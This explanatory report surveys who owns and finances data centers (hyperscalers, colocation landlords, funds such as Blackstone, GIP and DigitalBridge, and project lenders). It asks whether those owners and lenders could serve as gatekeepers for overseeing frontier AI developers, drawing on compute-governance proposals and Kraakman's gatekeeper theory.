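# Who Owns and Finances Data Centers, and Whether They Could Help Oversee AI

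## What would it mean to oversee AI through the buildings it runs in?

A data center is an industrial building that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network connections and physical security. AI developers train their largest models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips wired together, and run the finished models there for the public. A developer may own none of the buildings or equipment it uses. Cloud companies rent out the chips, property companies rent out the halls that house them, banks and investment funds provide the financing, and utilities and telecommunications carriers supply power and network connections.

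Several proposals from governments and researchers for overseeing the most capable AI systems rely on control over computing power. Most of these concern chipmakers or cloud companies. Fewer people have looked at the *physical layer*, which is the land, buildings, power supply, cooling and fiber that the computers depend on. Landlords and lenders can turn away customers, so in principle they might refuse an AI developer that hides its identity or handles dangerous models carelessly. Whether they could do so in practice depends on what they know about their customers and what their contracts and the law allow.

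### From the developer down to the lender

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, needs tens of thousands of chips for several months to train a new model. It rents them from a cloud provider and sends its software and data over the network, so its staff need never enter the data center. The provider may be a *hyperscaler*, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs computing at very large scale in data centers it owns or leases. It may instead be a *neocloud*, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips, often using leased buildings and borrowed money. The provider may own the chips or lease them from another company that bought them to lease out.

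The data center operator keeps the hall powered, cooled and guarded. A cloud provider with its own building does this itself. Otherwise it buys *colocation*, which is space, power and cooling in someone else's data center for computers that the tenant supplies. Retail colocation provides some racks in a shared room, while wholesale colocation provides a whole floor or building. A job of this size would need the wholesale kind. The operator may own the building or rent it from a property company or an *infrastructure fund*, which pools investors' money to buy long-lived assets such as data centers and power plants. Here, *landlord* means any owner or operator that leases space and power to others. A lender finances the building and often the chips as well. A utility delivers the electricity, and a fiber carrier provides the data connection.

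That makes eight parties, though one company often fills several of these roles. Pilz and Heim (2023) reduced the possible arrangements to four in *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry.

| Arrangement | Who runs the building, power and cooling | Who owns the computers | Who uses the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise data center | The user | The user | The user |
| Colocation | A landlord | The tenant | The tenant |
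| Cloud from the provider's own building | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | Cloud customers |
| Cloud from a leased building | A landlord | The cloud provider | Cloud customers |

When a cloud provider leases its building, the landlord has a contract with the cloud provider but not with the AI developer, which is the cloud provider's customer.

The industry measures data centers in megawatts of electrical capacity, because owners seldom publish what computers are inside. Pilz and Heim convert megawatts to chips using Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20-megawatt site could hold roughly 16,000 chips (20,000 ÷ 10.2 × 8). This conversion is crude because each generation of chips does more computing per watt, part of a site's capacity goes to cooling or stands in reserve, and computers rarely run at full draw. A landlord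 whose tenant takes 100 megawatts can tell that the operation is large, but can't work out from the power capacity how much computing the tenant does.

### Why computing power attracted regulators

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why computing power, or *compute*, gives regulators a better way to govern AI than its other technical ingredients, data and algorithms. People can copy and share data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips because it needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. Chips and the operations they perform are also easy to count, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making chips.

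This last point is strongest for chip manufacture and does not necessarily apply to buildings. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) attributes nearly 70–75 percent of the world's hyperscale or cloud-linked capacity to six firms, but the estimate relies on proxies because companies do not disclose exact shares. It also counts capacity by the companies that operate it, which may not own the buildings.

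Training an AI model leaves a regular pattern in a data center's electricity use, because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this pattern to detect training that an operator had declared to be *inference*, the running of an already trained model. In simulated power data, where the operator did not try to disguise the pattern, their method caught at least 96 percent of these training runs and raised false alarms 1 percent of the time. It needed only a meter that takes two readings a second. However, the assumption that frontier-scale training needs one large, visible cluster has weakened. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that newer training methods could let developers spread such a run over scattered hardware.

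### The compute-provider proposals of 2023 and 2024

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and who controls them, a duty called *know-your-customer*, or KYC. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government place a similar duty on companies that supply computing power. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

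Their scheme sets a threshold for total computing operations, high enough to cover only the developers of the largest models. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert their billing records into operations and track how close a customer is to the threshold, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent. Before the customer crosses it, the provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and *beneficial owners* (the people who ultimately own or control the company), and a general statement of purpose. The provider checks these against government registries, reports customers who fit a high-risk profile, and stops service where the rules require it. Egan and Heim saw this as an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can end rented access at any moment, while a government cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

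They also drew two warnings from the banking precedent. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise try to avoid reporting by splitting up a training run.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the proposal from identity checks to four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft, with guards and locks as well as software. As record keepers, they would retain information on who used how much computing, and they already hold most of this information. As verifiers, they would confirm a customer's identity and check that its activity matched what it had declared. As enforcers, they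 would restrict or withdraw access, for instance by refusing to start a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

A cloud provider can verify only some facts about its customers' work, and this limit matters for everything further down the chain. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could probably tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate the computing used, without reading the customer's code. To establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, it would need to see the code and data directly. Techniques that would let a customer prove such facts without exposing its secrets had not yet been shown to work. Heim and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, since both gain from false reporting, which makes outside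 scrutiny necessary.

These authors had a live legal model in front of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Rahman notes was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under it the Commerce Department proposed, in 2024, that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run at that threshold would take around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. In the eight-chip servers described above, so many chips would draw about 77 megawatts before any cooling, which is more than a landlord or a utility could overlook. (US export rules already require customer checks in some data center transactions, on a separate legal basis.)

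Yet both proposals are aimed mainly at cloud companies. Egan and Heim say this explicitly, though they would consider extending their scheme to hardware suppliers and to companies that use their own chips, which they thought would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues focus on firms that "own and operate data centers", as if the company that rents out the chips always ran the building too. This was a fair simplification when they wrote. In 2023, Pilz and Heim had the impression that large AI clusters sat mostly in data centers their users owned, although an industry expert told them that Microsoft's cloud business often used colocation when it expanded into new regions.

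When a cloud provider rents its building, the four roles split between it and the landlord. The landlord controls the doors and employs the guards, so it does part of the securing, while the cloud provider keeps the records of chip-hours. The cloud provider can suspend a single account, whereas the landlord's physical means, the power supply and the right of entry, are blunter and limited by the lease. Lenders have none of the four roles. We therefore still need a theory that is not built around cloud companies to work out what landlords and *financiers*, the suppliers of debt and outside equity, could contribute.

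### What makes a gatekeeper work

Legal scholars have such a theory. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but could disrupt by withholding cooperation the wrongdoer needs. These third parties are called *gatekeepers*. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were among the leading cases.

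Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to act on their own.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
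4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman's conditions are meant for a lawmaker deciding whether to create a duty, but they can be rearranged into four tests for comparing candidates as different as a landlord, a bank and a power company. The first test is whether the gatekeeper can find out what it needs to know, which comes from the condition that detection be possible at reasonable cost. The second is whether it has the power to prevent misconduct, through legal rights or physical means. The third is whether it has a motive to do so, from self-interest or from law, which combines the requirement that gatekeepers will act with the point about private incentives. The fourth, from the clause about market alternatives, is whether its refusal is hard to get around. Kraakman's opening condition, which concerns whether direct penalties on AI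 developers would suffice, is not among the tests because facts about landlords can't settle it.

A pharmacist filling a prescription illustrates the tests. The prescription identifies the patient, the permitted drug and dose, and the doctor responsible. The pharmacist keeps the drug behind the counter and may legally refuse to sell it. Pharmacists earn money from sales but can lose their license over an improper one, so their motive to refuse is stronger than their motive to sell. A customer who is refused faces the same rule at other pharmacies. Forgers and illegal sellers still get some drugs through, but the system is useful anyway. The pharmacist also doesn't need to diagnose anyone, because a doctor has already made that difficult judgment and the pharmacist only checks a document. Similarly, a landlord with no expertise in AI might be able to check a license or an auditor's certificate,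 if a competent body issued one.

Without such a document and such a rule, the tests are harder to pass, most clearly the test of motive. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, which is part of what makes them useful. A landlord gains nothing from a tenant's recklessness as such, but it loses rent if the tenant leaves. Its contracts also give it a reason not to act against the tenant. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) describes a colocation provider's service-level agreements, which promise a certain quality of service, as a financial risk to the provider. Lawmakers have sometimes relied on commercial interest anyway. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) recounts how courts and legislatures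 assumed that market incentives would be enough to make online platforms police bad actors, and so left the platforms almost free of liability for the bad actors who use them.

Law can supply the missing motive and some of the missing knowledge. The legal study *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators who require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and to pressure those who break the rules. It adds that a badly designed version of this system gives private firms broad, unaccountable power. That is a serious objection when those firms would be deciding who may develop AI.

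The remaining difficulty is that customers and tenants can get around a refusal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split its work among several others or move to another jurisdiction. A tenant turned away by one landlord can do the same, unless other suitable buildings are scarce or their owners apply the same rule.

### Identifying users and judging their conduct

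Discussions of overseeing AI through its suppliers conflate two aims. One is to know who is using large amounts of computing. The other is to make that use depend on safe conduct through a *safety condition*, a term in a lease, loan, permit or license that ties access to how the developer manages the risks of its models. Sastry and colleagues similarly treat visibility and enforcement as separate capacities that control of computing could give governments.

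The aims require different kinds of gatekeeper. Kraakman, in Zittrain's summary, distinguished three kinds: whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria; and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long and close relationship. Identifying users requires a whistleblower or at most a bouncer, because a supplier can gather a company's name, its owners and the size of its order before signing a contract. A safety condition that nobody else certifies requires a chaperone, because the relevant facts lie inside the developer's work and change from one model to the next, and even a cloud provider cannot see most of them at present.

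Mistakes also do more harm under a safety condition. A wrongly flagged identity check may mean a delay and some paperwork, but a landlord that cuts the power after wrongly judging a developer unsafe shuts down a business and disrupts every customer who depends on it. Kraakman counted such harm to innocent third parties among the drawbacks of any gatekeeping duty.

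## Who owns data centers, and how concentrated is the ownership?

Hyperscalers own a little more than half of the data center capacity they use and rent the rest. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that they accounted for 48 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, in 1,360 large data centers. Businesses that keep computers on their own premises had 32 percent, and landlords serving customers other than hyperscalers had the remaining 20 percent.

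The landlords' total must also include the buildings that hyperscalers lease. Synergy, a market-research firm, says hyperscalers own "almost 60%" of their capacity. Hyperscalers use 48 percent of world capacity, so if they own 60 percent of that, they lease about 19 percent of world capacity. Adding this to the landlords' other 20 percent gives 39 percent, which is probably a little low. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* lists Synergy's breakdown as 26 percent of world capacity owned by hyperscalers and 22 percent leased by them. On those figures, hyperscalers own 54 percent of the capacity they use, and landlords hold 42 percent of the world's capacity.

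| Share of world capacity (percent) | 2018 | 2025 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by hyperscalers | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| Leased by hyperscalers | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| Other colocation | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Companies' own premises | 56 | 32 | 19 |
| *Landlords' total (leased by hyperscalers plus other colocation)* | *32* | *42* | *41* |

The landlords' share hardly changes in the forecast, but hyperscalers rent more of their capacity. Hyperscalers rented under a third of it in 2018 and rent about half now, and the forecast has them renting two-thirds by 2031. A landlord that depends on a few very large tenants loses more by turning one away, so the trend weakens its motive to act as a gatekeeper.

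DC Byte, another firm that tracks the industry, found less leasing than Synergy. According to its *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026), colocation supplied about a third of the live capacity of ten leading hyperscalers at the end of 2025, whereas Synergy's breakdown implies 46 percent. Microsoft gets around 40 percent of its capacity from colocation, Amazon 30, Google 20 and Meta 12, while Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the neocloud CoreWeave rent all or nearly all of theirs.

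The two firms' figures cannot be reconciled exactly from their published methods, but two differences probably explain much of the gap. Synergy covers a broader set of companies, including software, gaming and e-commerce firms, and smaller companies tend to rent more. Synergy also counts leased buildings, while DC Byte counts colocation, and DC Byte may not class a building as colocation if a hyperscaler leases it empty and installs its own cooling.

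DC Byte and Synergy also disagree about whether the leased share is rising or falling, which matters more for landlords' future influence. DC Byte found that colocation's share had nearly doubled in eight years, from about a sixth, and puts it at 44 percent of the hyperscale capacity that companies have committed to or are building. Synergy puts the leased share of hyperscale capacity at 45 percent in 2018 and projects a fall to 40 percent by 2031. Both could be right if leasing rises for a few years, as current projects open, and then falls.

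A data center can also change owners while running as before. In November 2026 Amazon agreed to sell most of two newly built campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, to a listed data center trust run by the investment firm Blackstone, and to rent them back. The trust would take 75.1 percent of 13 buildings with 647 megawatts, which the parties value at $5.0 billion in all, according to a summary of the filing in secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026). The leases run for 12 years, and two renewals could extend them to 32.

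These buildings are *powered shells*, meaning the landlord supplies the structure and a power connection and the tenant fits out the interior. The leases are *triple-net*, so the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep. The price works out to under $8 million a megawatt. In June 2026 the landlord Digital Realty (2026) valued three data centers in Virginia at $7.8 billion for 288 megawatts, or $27 million a megawatt, including the cost of finishing them. Land prices explain part of the difference, but much of it is presumably the electrical and cooling equipment that a shell lacks. A landlord that owns only the shell can enforce its lease but has no cooling plant or electrical room of its own to run.

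### The main landlords

The table lists current owners and active US capacity in 2025. The capacity figures come from ABI Research's *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S* (2026). ABI measures the power drawn by the computers, excluding cooling.

| Landlord | Active US capacity (MW) | Main owners | How they came to own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | 995 | Stock-market investors | Listed company |
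| QTS | 811 | Blackstone | Bought in 2021 |
| Digital Realty | 686 | Stock-market investors | Listed company |
| CyrusOne | 674 | KKR and BlackRock's GIP | Bought in 2022 |
| Aligned | 548 | GIP, MGX and the AI Infrastructure Partnership | Bought in July 2026 |
| DataBank | 544 | DigitalBridge funds and others | SoftBank bought DigitalBridge in September 2026 |
| Switch | 445 | DigitalBridge funds and IFM | As for DataBank |
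| Vantage | 314 | DigitalBridge funds, Silver Lake and others | As for DataBank |
| Centersquare | 229 | Brookfield | Formed by merger in 2024 |

Equinix leads the table but is an unlikely host for a frontier training run. Its 91 US sites average 11 megawatts, and it specializes in connecting many companies' networks in the same building. Aligned has 15 US data centers, which average 37 megawatts. Like Aligned, QTS, Vantage and CyrusOne build for tenants that want large amounts of power at one site.

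Blackstone's holdings extend well beyond QTS. *Blackstone Reports Record AUM, Strong Earnings Powered by Data Centers* (Pascus, 2026) reports that the firm's chief executive valued its data center business at $180 billion in July 2026. In April he had put the portfolio, including sites under construction, at over $150 billion. Blackstone paid about $10 billion for QTS, and its *Portfolio Insights* reports that QTS grew by more than 900 percent in the next three and a half years.

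In 2024 Blackstone agreed to buy AirTrunk, the largest operator in the Asia-Pacific region, for A$24 billion. AirTrunk then had more than 800 megawatts committed to customers and land for over a gigawatt more. Blackstone has since taken a significant minority stake in Rowan, a US developer that builds for hyperscalers, according to Quinbrook's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Announces Strategic Recapitalization* (2026).

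Blackstone is also tied to Digital Realty, a competitor of QTS with over 300 sites in more than 30 countries. Blackstone owned a blended 64 percent of the three Virginia data centers that Digital Realty valued in June. A single hyperscaler fully leases each building on 15-year terms. Digital Realty bought out Blackstone's stake for $3.5 billion, including $2.3 billion in Digital Realty shares, which made Blackstone a shareholder. Blackstone and Digital Realty still run joint ventures in Virginia, Paris and Frankfurt.

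Two other investment groups control more US capacity than QTS has. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought the infrastructure investor Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) in 2024. GIP and the private equity firm KKR had already bought CyrusOne for $15 billion, and GIP has now bought into Aligned.

The other group is DigitalBridge, which manages about $108 billion of digital infrastructure (Baldock, 2026, *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*). The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed its purchase of DigitalBridge on September 30, 2026. DigitalBridge's funds hold large stakes in Zayo, a big fiber network operator, and in three data center landlords, Vantage, Switch and DataBank. The three landlords together have 1,303 megawatts of active US capacity, more than Equinix.

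SoftBank bought DigitalBridge, which manages the funds that hold stakes in these buildings, rather than buying the buildings outright. Much of the money in those funds comes from other investors. DigitalBridge keeps its own chief executive, Marc Ganzi, and Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026) describes it as a controlled subsidiary under separate management.

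Ganzi was nonetheless open about the aim in a Financial Times interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026). He said SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was seeking control of three layers of a cake: AI models through SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, chips through its stake in the designer Arm, and power and data centers through DigitalBridge.

### The Aligned purchase

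The sale of Aligned brought a landlord, a hyperscaler, a chipmaker and a frontier developer into the same ownership group. BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX launched the AI Infrastructure Partnership with Nvidia in September 2024. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Singapore's state investment company Temasek and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined later, according to ESG Dive. The partnership aimed to raise $30 billion of equity and, with borrowing, to invest up to $100 billion.

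Aligned was the partnership's first investment. The partnership, MGX in its own right, and GIP announced the deal in October 2025 and closed it on July 21, 2026. They bought all of the equity from funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and its co-investors, in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion, including debt. Aligned Data Centers (2026) lists 51 campuses in the US and Latin America, with more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity. The buyers committed a further $5 billion for expansion. Aligned kept its chief executive and its Dallas headquarters, and the new owners promised it "operational independence".

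One purchase this large can distort a year's statistics. S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026) reports that private equity supplied 72 percent of the $63.35 billion invested in US data centers in 2025. That total includes the $40 billion purchase of Aligned, which had not yet closed. Without it, private equity's share would be about 24 percent.

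Part-ownership by tenants and suppliers could make a landlord less willing to enforce conditions or refuse tenants. Microsoft rents around 40 percent of its capacity, so it is the kind of customer Aligned wants. If Aligned enforced a condition against Microsoft, it would be acting against one of its own investors. Nvidia sells more chips when data centers fill up, whoever the tenant is, so it has little reason to want Aligned to turn tenants away. The compute-provider proposals of 2024 warned of a similar conflict where a cloud company and an AI developer are close partners, and here the conflict also affects the company that owns the building.

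A data center owner that refused to serve an investor's competitor would be suspected of protecting the investor. If Aligned turned away a rival of xAI on safety grounds, for example, the rival could reasonably ask whether safety was the real reason, and neither the public nor a court could easily tell. Customer checks also depend on AI developers telling landlords about their plans, and a developer might hesitate to do so if a competitor had invested in the landlord.

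On the other hand, landlords generally know little about AI, and Microsoft and Nvidia could supply the expertise. In its statement, Aligned promises "strategic insight" into AI technology. The technology companies also invested through a partnership that BlackRock's chief executive chairs, so they may have no direct say in which tenants Aligned accepts. Whether they do depends on the size of their stakes, who appoints Aligned's directors and what commercial information the investors receive, none of which the closing statement discloses.

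SoftBank's position raises the same problem with fewer parties. It is a major investor in OpenAI, and Vantage is building sites for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that private equity firms often have a say in the business decisions of companies they invest in. It suggests that SoftBank could use this influence to steer data center operators toward Arm-based chips and toward electricity from its own energy subsidiary. The same influence could bear on a decision about a tenant. (State-backed investors such as MGX and Temasek can also bring a deal under foreign-investment review.)

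### Index funds on both sides of the lease

The stock market creates a looser form of common ownership. *Index funds*, which buy the shares that make up a market index, hold stock in Equinix, Digital Realty, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the largest index funds, so they are among the biggest shareholders of both landlords and tenants.

Their rights as shareholders are limited. They can meet managers, ask questions, and vote on directors, mergers and shareholder proposals, though most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. They cannot demand to read a tenant's lease or order a company to refuse a customer, because US corporate law leaves such decisions to the board and its executives. An index fund also can't credibly threaten to sell a stock while it remains in the index. US securities rules further discourage large passive investors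 from trying to influence control of a company, because those who try lose the right to file a short disclosure form.

BlackRock has two kinds of power over landlords. Its index funds hold a minority of the votes at Digital Realty, while its subsidiary GIP belongs to a group that owns all of Aligned's equity and can replace the board. An investor that wanted landlords to check their customers more carefully could instruct a company it controls, but at a listed landlord it would have to persuade the directors or help vote them out.

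### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*. It is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

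By brand, the US data center market is far from concentrated. ABI puts total active US capacity at 17.2 gigawatts. Amazon has 2.3 gigawatts, or 13.4 percent, which contributes 179 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of each company's squared percentage share). Meta contributes 76, Microsoft 49 and Equinix 33. All 25 companies on ABI's list add up to 465. The remaining 18 percent of capacity belongs to companies smaller than any on the list, which could add at most about 20 more points.

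Grouping the brands by owner raises the index to 528. Vantage, Switch and DataBank become a single DigitalBridge entry with 7.6 percent of the market, and CyrusOne and Aligned become a single GIP entry with 7.1 percent.

A developer looking for space to rent has fewer companies to choose from, since it cannot lease a hall that Meta built for itself. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave mainly use their capacity themselves or sell it as cloud computing. The other 19 companies on the list can serve as a proxy for the market in rented space.

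| Market | HHI by brand | HHI by ultimate owner |
|---|---|---|
| All active US capacity | 465 | 528 |
| The 19 largest landlords only | 684 | 980 |

Common ownership matters much more among landlords, where it raises the index by over 40 percent, almost to the moderate range. Both landlord figures are somewhat too high because they leave out landlords too small for ABI's list. The owner figures also treat each large stake as full control, although KKR co-owns CyrusOne, IFM co-owns Switch, and several investors share Aligned. Even under the extreme assumption that Microsoft's own data centers, Aligned and CyrusOne form one block, the index for all US capacity would rise only slightly, to about 627.

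The index does not account for vacancy, so a tenant may struggle to find another building even where the score is low. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of it vacant. That leaves about 150 megawatts across all those markets, roughly enough for two of the 60,000-chip clusters described in the 2024 proposals, if the space were all in the right places. At present, a developer that lost its lease could wait a long time for a replacement of the same size.

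Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts about 45 gigawatts of planned US capacity from 74 companies, only seven of which are hyperscalers. A shortage of capacity may give a landlord some power over a tenant for a year or two. As more of this capacity is built, a refusal by one landlord alone would probably delay a large developer without stopping it.

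### What public data leave out

Estimates of total capacity differ so much that any market share is rough. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, an industry body, puts US data centers at 29.2 gigawatts, while ABI puts them at 17.2. IDCA measures all the electricity that data centers consume and ABI only the part that reaches the computers, but cooling and other overheads are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Using IDCA's total to calculate market shares would lower the index by brand from 465 to about 160. ABI's own figures are also hard to reconcile. It estimates that Amazon has 2.3 gigawatts active in the US, but reports that Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in 2025 alone, presumably worldwide.

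ABI also doesn't make clear how it counts leased buildings. It lists Oracle with 470 megawatts and CoreWeave with 212, although DC Byte found that both rent almost all their capacity. ABI may be counting some of those megawatts a second time under the landlords' names.

Planned capacity can make a company look much bigger than it is. Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts covers operating and planned sites in several countries, and ABI found only 548 megawatts active in the US. S&P Global counted 3,988 US data centers in late 2025, but a third of those were still planned or under construction. Companies announcing their own projects don't exclude marketing claims about future capacity, but Synergy says it does, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*.

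A data center's ultimate owners are harder to trace than its capacity. Often a fund owns the project through a company created only to hold it, and the fund's investors may be pension funds or foreign states that property registers don't name. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Blackstone to ask which data center companies it had invested in, who controlled each one and how they made decisions, which suggests that public records don't hold the answers. Her letter also differs from ABI on Centersquare's capacity, which it puts at 320 megawatts and ABI at 229.

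None of these capacity figures separates AI from other computing, so a megawatt that runs a bank's payroll counts the same as one that trains a frontier model. ABI's ranking includes companies with roots in Bitcoin mining, such as Hut 8, which has 240 active megawatts. Hut 8 has signed a 15-year lease for a Louisiana campus that will run Anthropic's models, but the first halls there will not open until 2027.

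## Who finances data centers, and what rights do they get?

Technology companies buy most of the chips in their data centers with their own money, while outside lenders provide much of the money for the buildings and their power supply. These lenders have detailed rights against the company that owns the building, which are meant to get the loan repaid. They usually have no contract with the AI developer whose models run there.

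### What a campus costs and who pays

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. The building costs $2.2 billion, at $11 million a megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. The equipment costs $5.6 billion, assuming AI hardware takes up 70 percent of the capacity at $40 million a megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, of which the building and power supply make up about a third.

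The estimate for the building and power, $13 million a megawatt, is close to what Meta expects to pay at two campuses described below. The equipment estimate is less certain. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a market overview by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $21 million to $31 million a megawatt for a finished site with chips and servers, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh's total is $41 million.

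Hyperscalers spend much of their own money on equipment. Outside debt goes largely to buildings and power supply, and often covers 70 to 80 percent of their value. On this campus, a loan for 75 percent of the building and power supply would be $1.95 billion, less than a quarter of the campus's total cost, and would give the lender a claim on the whole building.

For the industry as a whole, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that hyperscalers' computing needs would require $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028. Outside capital would supply more than half. Debt would supply about 40 percent of the total, including $800 billion from *private credit* (funds that lend directly to companies, not through a bank or the public bond market), $200 billion from corporate bonds, and $150 billion from securities backed by pools of assets.

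The $2.9 trillion figure now looks low. It averages $725 billion a year for the whole world, while another law firm's survey, Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, reports forecasts of $700 billion in capital spending in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone. Some of that is for things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amazon has since raised its 2026 forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion.

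Private lenders may also provide more of the money than Morgan Stanley expected. In October 2026 the chief executive of Ares, a large private credit firm, estimated that AI would need more than $5 trillion in capital through 2030, including about $2 trillion for buildings and power. He saw financing moving from equity and highly rated debt toward private credit and loans to riskier borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters. Ares makes money from such loans, so he has an interest in the forecast.

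### How a project gets its money

The company that starts a project, its *sponsor*, first spends its own money on land and a power connection. It then sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to own this one project and borrow against it. If the project fails, the lenders can take what the SPV owns but generally not the sponsor's other property. The arrangement also protects the lenders, because the sponsor's other creditors can't easily claim the project's assets.

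Next, the SPV signs a tenant. Lenders pay close attention to this step because the rent repays the loan. Ares leases its buildings to highly rated hyperscalers before construction is finished, for terms of 12 to 15 years with no right to terminate. First leases at Blackstone and at Blue Owl, another investment firm, mostly run 15 to 20 years.

The tenant's credit largely determines how risky the debt is. Clifford Chance (2026) explains that when a highly rated hyperscaler leases a whole campus and guarantees the rent or the building's value, the rating of the project's bonds follows the tenant's own. The rating agency KBRA rated $14 billion of notes BBB for a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan, where Oracle is the only tenant and guarantees the rent. S&P rated the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus A+, four notches higher.

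Once it has a signed lease, the SPV takes out a construction loan, which the lender pays out in installments as the building goes up. The sponsor covers the remaining cost, which would be $650 million in the 200-megawatt example.

Once the tenant has moved in and started paying rent, the project is safer, and the SPV can replace the construction loan with longer-term debt. The construction lenders get their money back and can lend it to the next project. To raise the new debt, the SPV may sell bonds or *securitize* the rent, which means pooling the income from one or more data centers and selling investors claims on it. Data center securitizations passed $30 billion worldwide in 2025, up from just over $10 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Private Credit, Tech Issuance fuelled by AI, and Increasing Leverage* (2026).

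By a rough calculation, this leaves the landlord little income after interest. If the rent, after costs, comes to 7 percent of the $2.6 billion spent on the building and power, the landlord receives $182 million a year. If the loan carries 6.58 percent interest, $128 million of that goes to interest, which leaves $54 million for the landlord and for paying down the loan. (Both rates come from deals described below.) A landlord that evicted its tenant would lose all $182 million and still owe the interest. Heavy borrowing therefore gives a landlord less reason to enforce any condition against a tenant that pays on time.

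### Meta's Hyperion campus

The financing of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combined several of these steps, because investors bought long-term bonds years before the site was due to open. The Information describes this financing as the first complicated data center deal to get a bond rating, and as a model for other technology companies.

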